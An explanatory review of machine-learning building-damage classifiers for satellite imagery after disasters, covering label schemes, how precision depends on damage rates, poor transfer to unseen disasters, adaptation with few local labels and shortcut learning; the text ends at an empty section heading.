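# AI damage maps after disasters: how they fail in unfamiliar places and who bears the errors

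## How damage maps are made and what changes in a new place

Building damage assessment means finding out which buildings a disaster has damaged, and how badly. Engineers can do it on foot, but a large earthquake or storm damages more buildings than ground teams can count quickly. Satellites and aircraft can photograph a whole city in one pass, so relief agencies get much of their early information from these images. People still draw most of the damage maps. Cioppa, Blua and colleagues (2026) explain in *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* that experts at services such as the European Union's Copernicus Emergency Management Service study the images and mark the damage by hand, which is slow, costly and hard to keep up when several disasters strike at once. A damage classifier is a machine-learning model that automates this work by assigning each building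 a damage level based on satellite or aerial images.

Most classifiers are trained on data from past disasters. The next disaster may involve a different hazard, strike a town with different roofs, or be imaged by a different satellite. Researchers call any such difference between a model's training data and the data it is later used on "distribution shift". It is a main reason why a classifier that scores well on old disasters can produce a poor map of a new one.

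### From image to decision

Microsoft's AI for Good Research Lab built HASTE, a platform that illustrates the whole process of making a damage map. HASTE and the workflows before it have supported 31 disaster responses since early 2023, according to *HASTE* (Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026).

Damage maps start with images taken by commercial satellites or survey aircraft after the event. Many classifiers compare the new image with an older one of the same place, but the older image may be missing or years out of date, and the new one may come from a different sensor at a different angle. Cloud can also hide half a city from an ordinary camera, though radar satellites can image the ground through it. HASTE avoids some of these problems by using only the image taken after the event.

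The next input is a set of building footprints, which are the outlines of buildings on a map. HASTE takes footprints from open collections such as those of Microsoft and the Overture Maps Foundation, and attaches each prediction to a footprint. Footprints introduce errors before any classifier runs. A house built after the outlines were drawn has no footprint, so a footprint-based map cannot show it as damaged. If an outline is a few metres off, the software assesses the garden instead of the roof. Another common source is OpenStreetMap, which volunteers maintain. Cioppa and colleagues point out that its gaps are worst where towns grow fast or few people contribute to the map.

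The classifier then uses the pixels to assess damage to each building. In one of HASTE's two methods, the model labels each pixel as background, intact building or damaged building, and the software calculates the share of pixels inside each footprint that are labelled damaged. It repeats the calculation with margins of 10 and 20 metres around the outline, because rubble spills outwards and outlines don't always line up with the image. Other classifiers crop a small image around each building and give a probability for each damage level. Both methods can produce a number, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a building counts as damaged. Where cloud blocks the view, HASTE marks the building as unknown.

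Before releasing a map, an analyst can estimate its error rates in the new disaster by having people label a sample of buildings there, called a validation sample. HASTE's report uses this sample to estimate the total number of damaged buildings, with a 95% confidence interval. However, the people labelling the sample usually look at the same imagery as the model, so the error rates measure agreement with an expert's reading of the imagery and don't count damage that both miss, such as damage under an intact roof.

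The finished map goes to organisations such as the American Red Cross and the World Food Programme, sometimes within hours. After the August 2023 wildfire on Maui, images of Lahaina became available at 9 a.m. Pacific time, and the lab delivered a map showing 1,700 damaged buildings by 1 p.m. In those first hours, agencies decide where to send search teams, how much shelter to prepare and how to route aid. Robinson and colleagues say the maps help set priorities but do not replace checks in the field.

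### xBD and the Joint Damage Scale

Much of what classifiers learn about damage comes from one public dataset, *xBD* (Gupta, Hosfelt and colleagues, 2019), which contains pairs of satellite images from before and after 19 disasters and covers about 45,000 square kilometres. Annotators outlined the buildings in the earlier image of each pair. The team laid those outlines over the later image, and annotators gave each one a damage level. Experts from the California Air National Guard, NASA and the US Federal Emergency Management Agency then reviewed random samples and corrected the 2–3% of labels they found to be wrong.

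The levels come from the Joint Damage Scale, which the team designed to cover fires, floods, storms, earthquakes and volcanic eruptions.

| Level | What the annotator looks for | Buildings |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no damage | No sign of water, burn marks, or harm to structure or shingles | 313,033 |
| 1, minor damage | Partly burnt, water around the building, volcanic flow nearby, roof elements missing, or visible cracks | 36,860 |
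| 2, major damage | Part of a wall or roof collapsed, volcanic flow encroaching, or water or mud around the building | 29,904 |
| 3, destroyed | Scorched, completely collapsed, partly or wholly covered by water or mud, or gone | 31,560 |

Annotators left another 14,011 buildings unclassified. Including them brings the total to 425,368, exactly half of the 850,736 outlines xBD is known for. The larger figure most likely counts each building twice, once on each image.

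Flood damage on this scale depends on the water around a building. A house with sound walls and roof counts as damaged if water surrounds it. If the water drains away before the satellite passes and leaves no visible trace, the same house counts as undamaged, even if its floors are ruined. The scale describes water in nearly the same words at levels 1 and 2, so the choice between them is largely up to the annotator. Guo, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured how much the rule matters in *Neighbourhood Shortcuts in Building Damage Assessment from Very-High-Resolution Satellite Imagery*. When they removed nearly everything outside the building from the images, a classifier's overall score (from 0 to 1) fell by 0.09 on floods and by 0.01 on other disasters.

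Gupta and colleagues did not present the scale as authoritative. They accepted some noise in the labels in order to cover so many hazards, and a view from above cannot match an inspection on foot. Other producers use different categories. Copernicus maps use "destroyed", "damaged" and "possibly damaged", but Cioppa and colleagues object that "possibly damaged" reflects the analyst's doubt more than the building's physical state.

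Many studies reduce the four damage levels to two, but they divide them at different points. Robinson and colleagues count minor damage as damage in their experiments, which makes about 24% of the classified buildings in xBD damaged. *Towards Label-Efficient Geospatial Foundation Model Adaptation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) groups minor damage with no damage, which makes the figure about 15%. Scores from the two kinds of study are not directly comparable, even on identical images.

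The geography of xBD is lopsided too. Eleven of the 19 disasters struck the United States, and none struck Africa or South America.

### Recall, precision and specificity

Researchers score a map by comparing it with reference labels, which are damage judgements people made in the field or from images. They summarise the result with three ratios. Recall is the share of damaged buildings that the map marks as damaged. Specificity is the share of undamaged buildings that it leaves unmarked. Precision is the share of marked buildings that are damaged, so it is the figure that matters to a team visiting marked buildings.

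Suppose a classifier with a recall of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 maps two towns of 1,000 buildings each. The disaster damaged 200 buildings in one town and 20 in the other.

| | Town with 200 damaged | Town with 20 damaged |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged and marked | 160 | 16 |
| Damaged but missed | 40 | 4 |
| Undamaged but marked | 40 | 49 |
| Undamaged and unmarked | 760 | 931 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.80 |
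| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Precision | 0.80 | about 0.25 |

The classifier is equally good at telling damaged from undamaged buildings in both towns. In the heavily damaged town four marks in five are right, and in the other only one in four. The lightly damaged town simply has more intact buildings to get wrong and fewer damaged ones to get right. The relation is short enough to write out:

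correct marks ÷ false marks = [recall ÷ (1 − specificity)] × [damaged buildings ÷ undamaged buildings]

The first bracket describes the classifier and here equals 16. The second describes the disaster and varies widely. In the Turkish town of İslahiye after the 2023 earthquakes, Guo and colleagues used labels for 2,496 buildings, of which 176 (about 7%) were damaged or destroyed. In Black River, Jamaica, after Hurricane Melissa in 2025, Robinson and colleagues estimated that 62% of buildings large enough to assess were damaged. The imaginary classifier above would have a precision of about 0.55 in İslahiye and 0.96 in Black River.

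When few structures are damaged, a model needs a very low false-positive rate to achieve high precision. *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024) gives the example of a city where 5% of structures are damaged. Even a system that finds all of them must wrongly flag fewer than 0.58% of the sound ones to reach 90% precision.

In *Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers*, Pinelo, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) measure this effect in a service they run to detect a type of ocean wave in satellite radar images. Their improved model had a precision of 0.996 on a test set in which half the images contained a wave. With the same threshold, precision was 0.927 on a test set in which 5% of the images did, roughly the share in operation. The formula above predicts 0.929. An older, weaker model fell much further, from 0.794 on the balanced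 test to 0.192 in operation. Many test sets are balanced in this way, and a relief agency that reads only the balanced score has no warning of the drop.

Moving the threshold helps to a limited extent. When Pinelo and colleagues raised it from 0.5 to 0.8 on a model already in service, precision rose from 0.192 to 0.464 and recall fell from 0.963 to 0.818. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but adds false negatives, and it does not change the model's ability to separate the two classes.

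### What can change between disasters

When Pinelo and colleagues ran their improved model on live data, precision was 0.794, well below the predicted 0.927, and recall fell to 0.669, although they had set the threshold to keep it at 0.80 or above. A change in the share of images containing a wave cannot explain the loss of recall, because recall is calculated only from images that contain one. The model had become worse at distinguishing images with a wave from those without. The same thing can happen to a damage classifier, and it helps to keep the possible causes separate.

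Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Transferability and Discriminability via Positive-Unlabeled Domain Adaptation for Building Damage Mapping*, describe the building images from a disaster as a mixture:

P(x) = π · P_damaged(x) + (1 − π) · P_undamaged(x)

Here x is the image of a building, π is the share of buildings that are damaged, and the other two terms describe what damaged and undamaged buildings look like in that event. The damage rate π can differ between places, as it does between the two towns in the table. The other terms can also differ, because the buildings or the images look different. In İslahiye, for example, snow brightened the ground around intact houses on the edge of the town, and three classifiers trained on xBD labeled between 3 and 11 of the 38 houses there as damaged.

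The link between appearance and damage can also change, so the same image may need a different label. An intact roof is good evidence of a sound house after a windstorm, because wind damages roofs first. It is weaker evidence after an earthquake, because a building can crack or collapse beneath a roof that looks whole from above. Labelling conventions can change the link too. *The Potential of Copernicus Satellites for Disaster Response* (2025) notes that the definitions of damage levels in xBD depend on the disaster. *Advancing All-Weather Building Damage Mapping to the Instance Level* (2026) found that, in a 2026 contest to map damage from optical and radar images, no severity level was consistently easy or hard to recognise across events.

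A changed damage rate and a changed appearance need different remedies. If the damage rate has changed, an agency can move the threshold or at least recalculate the precision to expect. Both require knowing the new rate, and Zhao and colleagues point out that it is hard to estimate soon after a disaster, when conditions are still changing. If the appearance has changed, engineers can try to adjust the model so that its internal representations of the new images resemble those of the old ones. Wang and colleagues warn that this can backfire when the damage rate has also changed. If a quarter of the buildings in the old images were damaged but only a fourteenth of those in the new images are, forcing the two sets to match overall makes the model represent some intact buildings in the new images like damaged ones in the old images.

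It is harder still to adapt a model when the link between how a building looks and whether it is damaged has changed. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), which is about medical scans, argues that standard adaptation methods offer no guarantee in this case, because the relation the model learned no longer holds. More unlabelled pictures of intact roofs will not show which ones cover a collapsed floor, so somebody has to look inside the buildings, or at least view them from the side.

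In a real disaster, these changes usually happen together. Robinson and colleagues cite tests across 13 disasters in which models trained on past events lost accuracy on new ones, but a drop in accuracy alone does not show how much each change contributed.

### Who pays for each kind of error

A missed building and a false mark harm different people. If the map leaves a collapsed house unmarked, a search team may pass by the people inside, or a planner may leave its newly homeless residents out of the shelter count. If the map marks a sound house as damaged, its occupants lose little and may even receive supplies they do not need. The harm falls on people elsewhere, who wait while a team inspects the wrong building or find that the supplies have run out. In the lightly damaged town in the table, a team that visits every marked building makes about three wasted trips for each useful one and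 still misses four damaged houses.

Whether false alarms or misses are worse depends on the decision. Pinelo and colleagues put precision first because the satellite returns to the same spot every 12 days, so a missed wave is mostly recoverable. People trapped under rubble can't wait that long, so searchers in the first days have reason to accept many false alarms in exchange for fewer misses. A programme that pays for repairs from a fixed budget months later may reasonably favour precision, provided that families the map missed have a way to come forward. *An Open-Source Tool for Mapping War Destruction at Scale in Ukraine* (2024) set its threshold to aim for 90% precision, to keep false alarms manageable across a country where most places were undamaged, and acknowledged that another use might need a different setting.

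Whoever picks the threshold therefore decides how to divide the harm between these groups. Cioppa and colleagues argue that the people who use the map should make that choice, rather than developers making it in advance by tuning a model to a single score.

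## Testing models on disasters they were not trained on

The usual test of a machine-learning model, training it on a random part of the dataset and scoring it on the rest, works badly for disaster images. Dataset builders cut the pictures of a damaged town into square tiles, so a random split puts some tiles from a hurricane into the training set and others, perhaps showing the next street, into the test set. The two sets then show the same kinds of roof, come from the same satellite and have much the same damage rate, similarities that an agency mapping the next hurricane cannot count on.

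A fairer test leaves one whole disaster, called a held-out event, out of training and uses it only to evaluate the model. Repeating this for every disaster in a dataset is called leave-one-event-out testing. Many well-known scores come from easier tests. xView2, the competition built around xBD, split its data by image rather than by disaster, so its scores do not measure strict generalisation across disasters, as *Beyond Static Semantics* (2026) points out.

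### How much a random split flatters a model

Shibli, Nascetti and Ban (2026) ran both kinds of test on the same models in *Shortcut Learning in Geospatial Foundation Model Embeddings for Cross-Disaster Damage Assessment*. They used each of four large pretrained image models to turn tiles into lists of numbers, then trained a simple classifier on those numbers to predict whether a tile contained at least one damaged building. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, for which guessing scores 0.5. The average score on xBD was 0.807 with a random split and 0.638 with held-out events. On BRIGHT, a dataset that pairs an ordinary image from before each disaster with a radar image from after it, the average fell from 0.818 to 0.568. The models' advantage over guessing shrank by a little over half on xBD and by nearly four fifths on BRIGHT.

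Part of the reason is that some disasters do far more damage than others. Shibli and colleagues gave every test tile a score equal to the share of damaged tiles in its event's training images, without looking at the tile itself. In random pairs of one damaged and one undamaged tile, the damaged tile had the higher score about 82% of the time on xBD and 72% on BRIGHT, counting ties as half. A model could therefore do well on a random split by identifying which disaster a tile comes from, without being able to recognise damage. The team also trained a classifier on only the hazard type, sensor, data source and pixel size. It scored 0.725 on a random split of xBD and 0.498, no better than guessing, on held-out events. These checks prove that a shortcut exists, but not that image models use it. For BRIGHT, the team also fed radar images to models in a format meant for colour photographs, so a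 system designed for radar might transfer better.

The gap also appears when the task is to grade individual buildings. Hasan and Yeum (2026), in *Keep Your Friends Close, and the Right Neighbours Closer*, used the building outlines supplied with xBD, so that only the damage level was in question. Their measure was F1, which combines precision and recall and is high only when both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

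A classifier that looked at each building on its own had a macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over damage levels) of 0.822 on the xView2 test images, but only 0.433 when the researchers held out each event from training in turn. They warn that the two protocols are not directly comparable, although a gap this large is hard to attribute to the choice of test buildings alone. Their own model, which also uses information from neighbouring buildings within a distance that depends on the hazard, scored 0.503 on the held-out events.

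### Early tests, 2019 to 2024

Researchers were testing transfer to new places before large public datasets were available. In *Structural Building Damage Detection with Deep Learning* (2019), Nex, Duarte and colleagues studied satellite, aircraft and drone images of earthquakes and explosions, which leave similar-looking damage. They tested a network on places it had not seen, with and without a little local training, and found that the results depended on the mix of training samples. *Multi-Hazard and Spatial Transferability of a CNN for Automated Building Damage Assessment* (Valentijn, Margutti and colleagues, 2020) compares its results with those of a similar test that Xu and colleagues published in 2019. In both, performance dropped when the training set did not include the test disaster, and how much it dropped depended heavily on which disasters were used for training and testing.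 In the best pairing, Xu's model reached 92% of the accuracy it had when trained on the test disaster itself. Both teams recovered some of the loss by adding between 10% and 25% of the new disaster's buildings to the training data, but Valentijn and colleagues doubt that relief workers could label so many in an emergency.

The release of xBD allowed broader tests. *RescueNet* (Gupta and Shah, 2020) trained a model on one group of xBD disasters and tested it on another. The score for finding buildings barely changed, from 0.79 to 0.77, but the damage score fell from 0.60 to 0.37. Evidently, damage varied more in appearance across disasters than buildings did. Benson and Ecker studied the same problem that year in *Assessing Out-of-Domain Generalization for Robust Building Damage Detection*.

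*A simple, strong baseline for building damage detection on the xBD dataset* (2024) reduced the winning model from the xView2 competition to a much simpler one and tested both on data that did not overlap with the training set. Both generalised badly, so the winning model's extra engineering had not solved the problem. Performance dropped most for minor and major damage, which were already the hardest levels to tell apart.

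### The Netherlands Red Cross study of 13 disasters

Valentijn and colleagues worked with 510, an initiative of the Netherlands Red Cross, to find out whether a relief organisation could use a model immediately after a disaster, before anyone had labelled any of the affected buildings. Their model took cropped images of each building from before and after the disaster, passed them through two separate networks, and combined the results to choose one of the four xBD damage levels. The data covered 175,289 buildings and 13 disasters, including hurricanes, tornadoes, floods, tsunamis and volcanic eruptions.

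In the comparison across 13 disasters, the team trained a separate model for each disaster on 80% of its buildings and tested it on another 10%, so no model was tested on an unfamiliar disaster. Performance still varied widely. Macro-F1 was above 0.7 for four disasters, while in five others the model missed every building at one or more damage levels. The team found no link between good performance and hazard type, region, number of buildings or satellite angle. The clearest pattern was that recall was lower for damage levels with fewer examples.

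To test transfer, the team held out the tornado in Joplin, Missouri, one of the easiest disasters in the first comparison, and flooding in Nepal, one of the hardest. On Joplin, a model trained only on another tornado, in Moore, Oklahoma, reached 80% of the macro-F1 of a model trained on Joplin itself. Training on two tornadoes and two hurricanes raised this to 93%, and adding a flood made the result slightly worse. On Nepal, the best model reached 53% of the macro-F1 of a model trained there. Its training data came from floods in the American Midwest, and adding other floods did not help. The model labelled every building in Nepal as having either no damage or major damage, and it mislabelled areas where the destruction was obvious.

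The study therefore supports using these models without local labels, but also gives reason for caution. A model nearly matched its local performance on a disaster it had never seen. But a relief agency could not have used any of the researchers' measurements to predict whether its results would resemble those for Joplin or those for Nepal, and the researchers concluded that someone may have to check part of the output by hand.

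I would not put much weight on the absence of a link with hazard or region, because 13 disasters across five hazards are too few to rule one out. That result also concerns how hard each disaster is for a model trained on it, not how well a model transfers to other disasters. This is probably the 13-disaster study that Robinson and colleagues cite for the loss of accuracy on new events, though only two of the 13 disasters provide evidence about that loss.

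Later work suggests that hazard type is a poor guide to how well a model will do on a new disaster. *On Transfer Learning for Building Damage Assessment from Satellite Imagery* (Bouchard, Rancourt and colleagues, 2022) gives scores for 18 xBD events with and without fine-tuning, which is further training to fit a model to its new task. Without fine-tuning, scores for hurricanes ranged from 0.09 for Michael to 0.79 for Florence, although both struck the United States. Scores for wildfires ranged from 0.41 to 0.92. Only the three tornadoes had consistent scores, from 0.78 to 0.89. In Hasan and Yeum's leave-one-event-out test, the building-by-building classifier had a macro-F1 between 0.38 and 0.51 for all seven hazards, so the differences between hazards were small compared with the differences between events of the same type.

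### The BRIGHT Challenge of 2026

The largest test so far is a contest held in spring 2026. For each place, teams received a sharp optical image taken before a disaster and a radar image taken afterwards. The two are hard to compare because a building looks quite different in radar. Teams had to find every building, outline it, and label it intact, damaged or destroyed. They trained on 244,976 labelled buildings from 14 disasters of seven types, including hurricanes and wildfires.

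*Advancing All-Weather Building Damage Mapping to the Instance Level*, the organisers' report, describes two phases. In the development phase, the organisers ranked teams on 32,840 more buildings from the same disasters and kept the labels hidden. In the final phase, they used 13,384 buildings from two 2025 disasters that were not in the training data, a wildfire in California and a hurricane in Jamaica. 157 people took part, and 46 teams stayed for the final phase.

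The contest used a strict score called mean average precision, or mAP. A predicted building counts as correct only if it has the right damage label and its outline overlaps the real one closely enough. Overlap is the area the two outlines share divided by the total area they cover. The software goes through the predictions from most to least confident and averages the precision at different levels of recall. It repeats this for each damage label and for overlap thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, and the mAP is the mean of all the results. A model can therefore judge a building's damage correctly and still lose points for an inaccurate outline, so a score of 0.18 does not mean that 18% of the buildings were right.

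Every team scored far lower on the new disasters. The best team in the development phase fell from 0.513 to 0.069, and the leaders of that phase lost between 70% and 86% of their scores. Two other teams led the final phase, with scores of 0.182 and 0.181. The rank correlation between the two phases was only 0.35, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The development rankings would therefore have been little help in choosing a model for Jamaica.

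### Why the scores fell

Overfitting to the leaderboard cannot be the main cause of the drop. The organisers trained their own baseline model with one fixed, default configuration, and its score fell even more steeply, from 0.184 to 0.021. Overfitting would help to explain why the rankings changed, however. Teams could submit up to 20 times a day in the development phase, so they could keep whatever changes happened to suit those particular images. The organisers think some of this was unavoidable.

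The second-placed team's model scored 0.267 on an ordinary split of the training data, but only 0.148 when the team held out whole events from the same data. This 45% loss is another check on the problem, and it doesn't depend on the public leaderboard. The team's final score of 0.181 was slightly higher than its held-out result, though the two are not strictly comparable because the events were different. Still, the held-out test gave the team a realistic idea of what to expect, which it could not have got from the development leaderboard.

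An unfamiliar type of hazard cannot explain the drop either, since the training data included both hurricanes and wildfires. The mix of damage was new. In the California wildfire test area, 4,729 of 7,321 buildings were destroyed, while in the Jamaica hurricane area, 3,307 of 6,063 were damaged but still standing. Thresholds suited to the average of 14 past disasters fit neither place. The first-placed team's system classified the type of disaster and then adjusted its thresholds, making it easier to label a building "destroyed" in a wildfire. It was the only ranked entry to score above 0.1 on the wildfire, although the other leading teams did adequately on the hurricane.

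The damage mix also affects the score directly. Average precision for a label tends to be lower when few buildings have that label, for the same reason that precision was lower in the earlier example's lightly damaged town. This may be why the leading teams scored only about 0.1 on intact buildings in the final but 0.24 to 0.34 on damaged ones, even though damaged buildings had been the hardest class during development. It does not explain the baseline's scores of 0.004 on damaged buildings and 0.003 on destroyed ones, because both were common in the test areas, which should have made high scores easier to reach.

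The remaining explanations are the place and the sensor, and the contest results cannot separate them. The organisers acknowledge that the two new events differed from the training data in sensor, season and geography, and nobody varied these one at a time. Brightness values in both the optical and the radar images differed from those in the training set, which is consistent with a sensor effect but could equally reflect different ground and buildings. With only two test events, the size of the drop is also uncertain. The contest was easier than real work in one respect, because the organisers had already aligned each radar image with its optical counterpart. In an emergency somebody has to do this quickly, and an alignment error of a few metres can be as large as a house.

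### From xBD to Pakistan, Louisiana and Türkiye

A different way to test transfer is to train on one dataset and test on another, which brings new annotators as well as new disasters. Gençoğlu and Ekenel (2026), in *Improved MambdaBDA Framework for Robust Building Damage Assessment Across Disaster Domains*, trained MambaBDA, one of the strongest published damage models, on xBD. They then tested it on the 2022 floods in Pakistan, Hurricane Ida in Louisiana in 2021, and the 2023 earthquakes in Türkiye. The overall score gives 30% of the weight to finding building pixels and 70% to grading their damage:

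| Test images | Finding buildings | Grading damage | Overall | Overall when trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xBD | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Pakistan floods | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| Hurricane Ida | 0.89 | 0.20 | 0.41 | not tested |
| Türkiye earthquakes | 0.84 | 0.0002 | 0.25 | 0.48 |

The model's overall score of 0.25 for Türkiye comes almost entirely from finding buildings. Its damage score is near zero because Gençoğlu and Ekenel combine the F1 scores for the four damage levels using a harmonic mean, which falls to almost zero if any one of them does. The model's F1 was essentially zero for minor damage and 0.03 for major damage, but 0.18 for destroyed buildings, which is poor but better than the combined score suggests.

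The last column helps separate poor transfer from a difficult dataset. In Pakistan, a model trained on local images scored 0.81, so the task was feasible and the xBD model did not transfer. In Türkiye, even the locally trained model scored only 0.48. That dataset is small, its before and after images are often misaligned, and more than 95% of its building pixels show no damage. The researchers also tested the xBD model on all the Turkish images and the local model on a fifth of them, so the two scores come from different test sets.

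Gençoğlu and Ekenel tested nine modified versions of the model, each with a different combination of three additions. One addition focuses training on difficult examples, another suppresses irrelevant background, and the third corrects small misalignments. The best version for each disaster raised the overall score from 0.30 to 0.57 in Pakistan, from 0.41 to 0.47 for Ida, and from 0.25 to 0.27 in Türkiye. The same combination scored highest in Pakistan and Türkiye, but a different one scored highest for Ida, where one version lowered the score to 0.31. The researchers could pick the best version because they had the labels for each test. An agency facing a new disaster would have to choose without them, so its expected gain is smaller.

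Hurricane Ida should have been an easy test, because xBD contains several hurricanes, most of them in the United States. Hasan and Yeum tested transfer to Ida with a separate dataset and supplied the building outlines, but their building-by-building classifier had a macro-F1 of only 0.275. Adding information about neighbouring buildings raised it to 0.335, with a score of 0.13 for destroyed buildings. Part of the difficulty is probably that destroyed buildings are rare. They made up only 0.26% of building pixels in the images Gençoğlu and Ekenel used. Cioppa and colleagues reviewed methods up to recent large pretrained models and concluded that generalising to unseen events and regions remains an open problem.

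### Removing every tornado from training

Wang and colleagues tested a model on the Joplin tornado without training it on any tornadoes. They removed the other two xBD tornadoes from the training data, which left 14 disasters, and counted minor damage as no damage. Without adaptation, the model's F1 for damaged buildings in Joplin was 0.386.

The same study gives a reason to doubt that the missing tornadoes explain the poor result on Joplin. The researchers also held out a volcanic eruption in Hawaii and the Santa Rosa wildfire in California, but left other disasters of the same type in the training set. The unadapted model scored 0.304 on the eruption and 0.413 on the wildfire, so training on the same type of disaster made little visible difference. The researchers do not report repeating the Joplin test with the other tornadoes put back, which would have isolated the effect of leaving them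 out. The training data for that test also still included hurricanes, which cause wind damage too.

### Adapting a model with a few local labels

Wang and colleagues then adapted the model to each new disaster using a small number of local labels. Their method, PANDA, needs people to mark some damaged buildings in the new images, 400 of them in the Joplin test. Nobody has to label undamaged buildings or estimate the damage rate. It works as follows:

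1. The researchers train a model on past disasters. One part of it, the feature extractor, turns an image of a building into a list of numbers. The other part, the classifier, turns those numbers into a probability of damage.
2. They freeze the classifier and adjust only the feature extractor. The aim is to represent buildings in the new disaster in a way that the old classifier can read correctly.
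3. For each class, damaged and undamaged, the software keeps a running average of the representations of buildings assigned to it. It compares every unlabelled building with the two averages and provisionally assigns the building to the closer one.
4. Early guesses are unreliable, so the software does not act on a single one. It starts each building at 50:50 and lets every new guess move the figure by a tenth of the way.
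5. A second, temporary classifier learns from the labelled damaged buildings and from these running guesses. When it is confident that a building is undamaged, the software uses that label for the current round of training, but does not store it. A mistake made early on can therefore disappear later.
6. The software trains the feature extractor on the labelled buildings and on those the temporary classifier is confident about, and skips the doubtful ones. It also pulls together the representations of buildings that appear to belong to the same class.
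7. After many rounds, the adapted feature extractor and the original frozen classifier produce the map.

Pulling two buildings' representations together in step 6 could do harm if the software has put the buildings in the same class by mistake. To limit this, Wang and colleagues use the penalty 2√(1 − s), where s is the similarity between the two representations. The resulting pull is proportional to √(1 + s), so a very dissimilar pair, which is more likely to be a mistake, influences training less than a similar pair.

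The adapted model's F1 was 0.917 on Joplin, 0.826 on the eruption and 0.911 on the wildfire. Most of the improvement came from the gradual labelling in steps 3 to 5. Without it, the Joplin score fell to 0.685, whereas without the pulling together it fell only to 0.910. The pulling together mattered more for the eruption, where removing it lowered the score to 0.739.

Local labels accounted for only part of the gain. DCPL, an existing method that adapts a model using unlabelled images alone, reached 0.882 on Joplin and 0.854 on the wildfire, though only 0.672 on the eruption. Such methods can also make a model worse. Another one, TPDS, raised the eruption score from 0.304 to 0.759 but lowered the wildfire score from 0.413 to 0.243. An agency with no local labels could not directly tell whether the method had helped or hurt.

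The first-placed team in the BRIGHT Challenge took a similar risk. It ran its model on the unlabelled test images, kept the confident predictions that fitted the type of disaster, and trained again using those predictions as labels. This step, along with combining several models, raised its score from 0.110 to 0.182. The organisers warn that a model trained on its own predictions can reinforce its own errors, and the contest did not measure how often this happened.

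Wang and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for why knowledge from past disasters is not enough. Let Y be the true state of a building in the new disaster, K the label that the rule learned from past disasters would give it, and Z the model's representation of the image. If Z contains nothing beyond what K already captures, then

H(Y | Z) ≥ H(Y | K)

where H is the uncertainty that remains about Y. When the old rule is right for some buildings and wrong for others, the right-hand side is greater than zero, and no classifier reading Z can be right every time. The argument does not prove that people must supply labels, because the missing information may be present in the new images themselves. DCPL's result on Joplin suggests that a method can sometimes extract it without help.

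A more realistic trial used the fires that struck Los Angeles in January 2025, with only 50 labelled damaged buildings for each fire:

| | Eaton Fire | Palisades Fire |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings, and share damaged | 26,280 (14%) | 7,799 (65%) |
| F1 without adaptation | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| F1 with DCPL, no local labels | 0.625 | 0.718 |
| F1 with ordinary training on 50 damaged and 50 undamaged buildings | 0.841 | 0.812 |
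| F1 with PANDA, 50 damaged buildings | 0.933 | 0.835 |

The unadapted model found almost no damaged buildings in either fire, although its training data included several wildfires. Its accuracy in the Eaton Fire was 86% because 86% of the buildings were undamaged. Fifty labels were enough to make the map useful in both places. In the Palisades Fire, ordinary training with 100 labels came close to PANDA, and the remaining errors were substantial. Using 400 labelled damaged buildings raised PANDA's score there from 0.835 to 0.923.

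Valentijn and colleagues put manual damage assessment at fewer than 100 buildings per hour per person, so 400 labels would take one person more than four hours, plus the time spent finding damaged buildings among intact ones. Analysts in a hurry are also likely to mark the most obvious wrecks, which may teach the model little about less visible damage. The results can also depend on the building outlines. When Wang and colleagues replaced the reference outlines with automatically drawn ones, the score for the eruption fell from 0.826 to 0.610, although the other two scores held up. All five disasters on which they tested PANDA struck the United States, the country that supplies most of xBD. Their results show that a few local labels can fix a failing model there, but not whether they would do so after an earthquake in a town of mud-brick houses.

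## Why models miss a damaged building among intact ones

Damage tends to come in patches, so most buildings have the same damage level as their neighbours. A wildfire burns whole streets, and a tornado flattens one row of houses but spares the next. A classifier can therefore score well by labelling every building in a wrecked area as damaged and every building in a mostly intact street as intact. It will then fail on exceptions, such as a single house brought down by an earthquake in an otherwise sound street. Melamed, Johnson and colleagues (2022) warned in *xFBD* that relief based on such maps would go to areas of widespread damage and could miss single damaged buildings elsewhere.

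### Shortcut learning

Relying on the surroundings in this way is an example of shortcut learning. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under different conditions. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but did no better than chance when the stars and moons swapped positions, because it had learned the positions instead of the shapes. An ordinary test set, with the same arrangement as the training set, could not have revealed this.

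Surroundings are a common source of shortcuts. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) found in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* that recognition algorithms generalise poorly to new environments, and Geirhos and colleagues cite their example of a network that recognises cows on grass but not on a beach. They also describe a pneumonia detector that identified which hospital an X-ray came from and relied on that hospital's pneumonia rate. A classifier takes the same kind of shortcut when it guesses damage from the disaster a tile belongs to, as in the checks by Shibli and colleagues, or from the street around a building.

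### Pasting one damaged building into an intact scene

Melamed and colleagues built the first test of this problem for damage maps. They started with images from before the 2018 earthquake and tsunami in Palu, Indonesia, and blended in one damaged building from the images taken afterwards. The result looks like a post-disaster image in which only one building is damaged. For the "before" picture they used another image from a different date, so that the two would also show ordinary differences in light and season.

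The five best entries in the xView2 competition almost completely failed this test. Their pixel-level F1 scores were between 0.07 and 0.11 for destroyed buildings and at most 0.02 for major damage. Scores for whole buildings were even lower, but those also penalised the models for merging neighbouring buildings into one shape. Some of the pasted buildings may also have shown no damage on the roof, and the researchers recommend filtering these out in future versions.

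They therefore looked for real cases and found 45 isolated damaged buildings. The fourth-placed xView2 model had an F1 of zero on them for both major damage and destruction. After further training on the synthetic images, its F1 rose to 0.51 for major damage and 0.19 for destruction. The improvement is encouraging, but 45 buildings is a very small sample, and they apparently came from the same disaster as the synthetic images.

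### Grouping buildings by their neighbours

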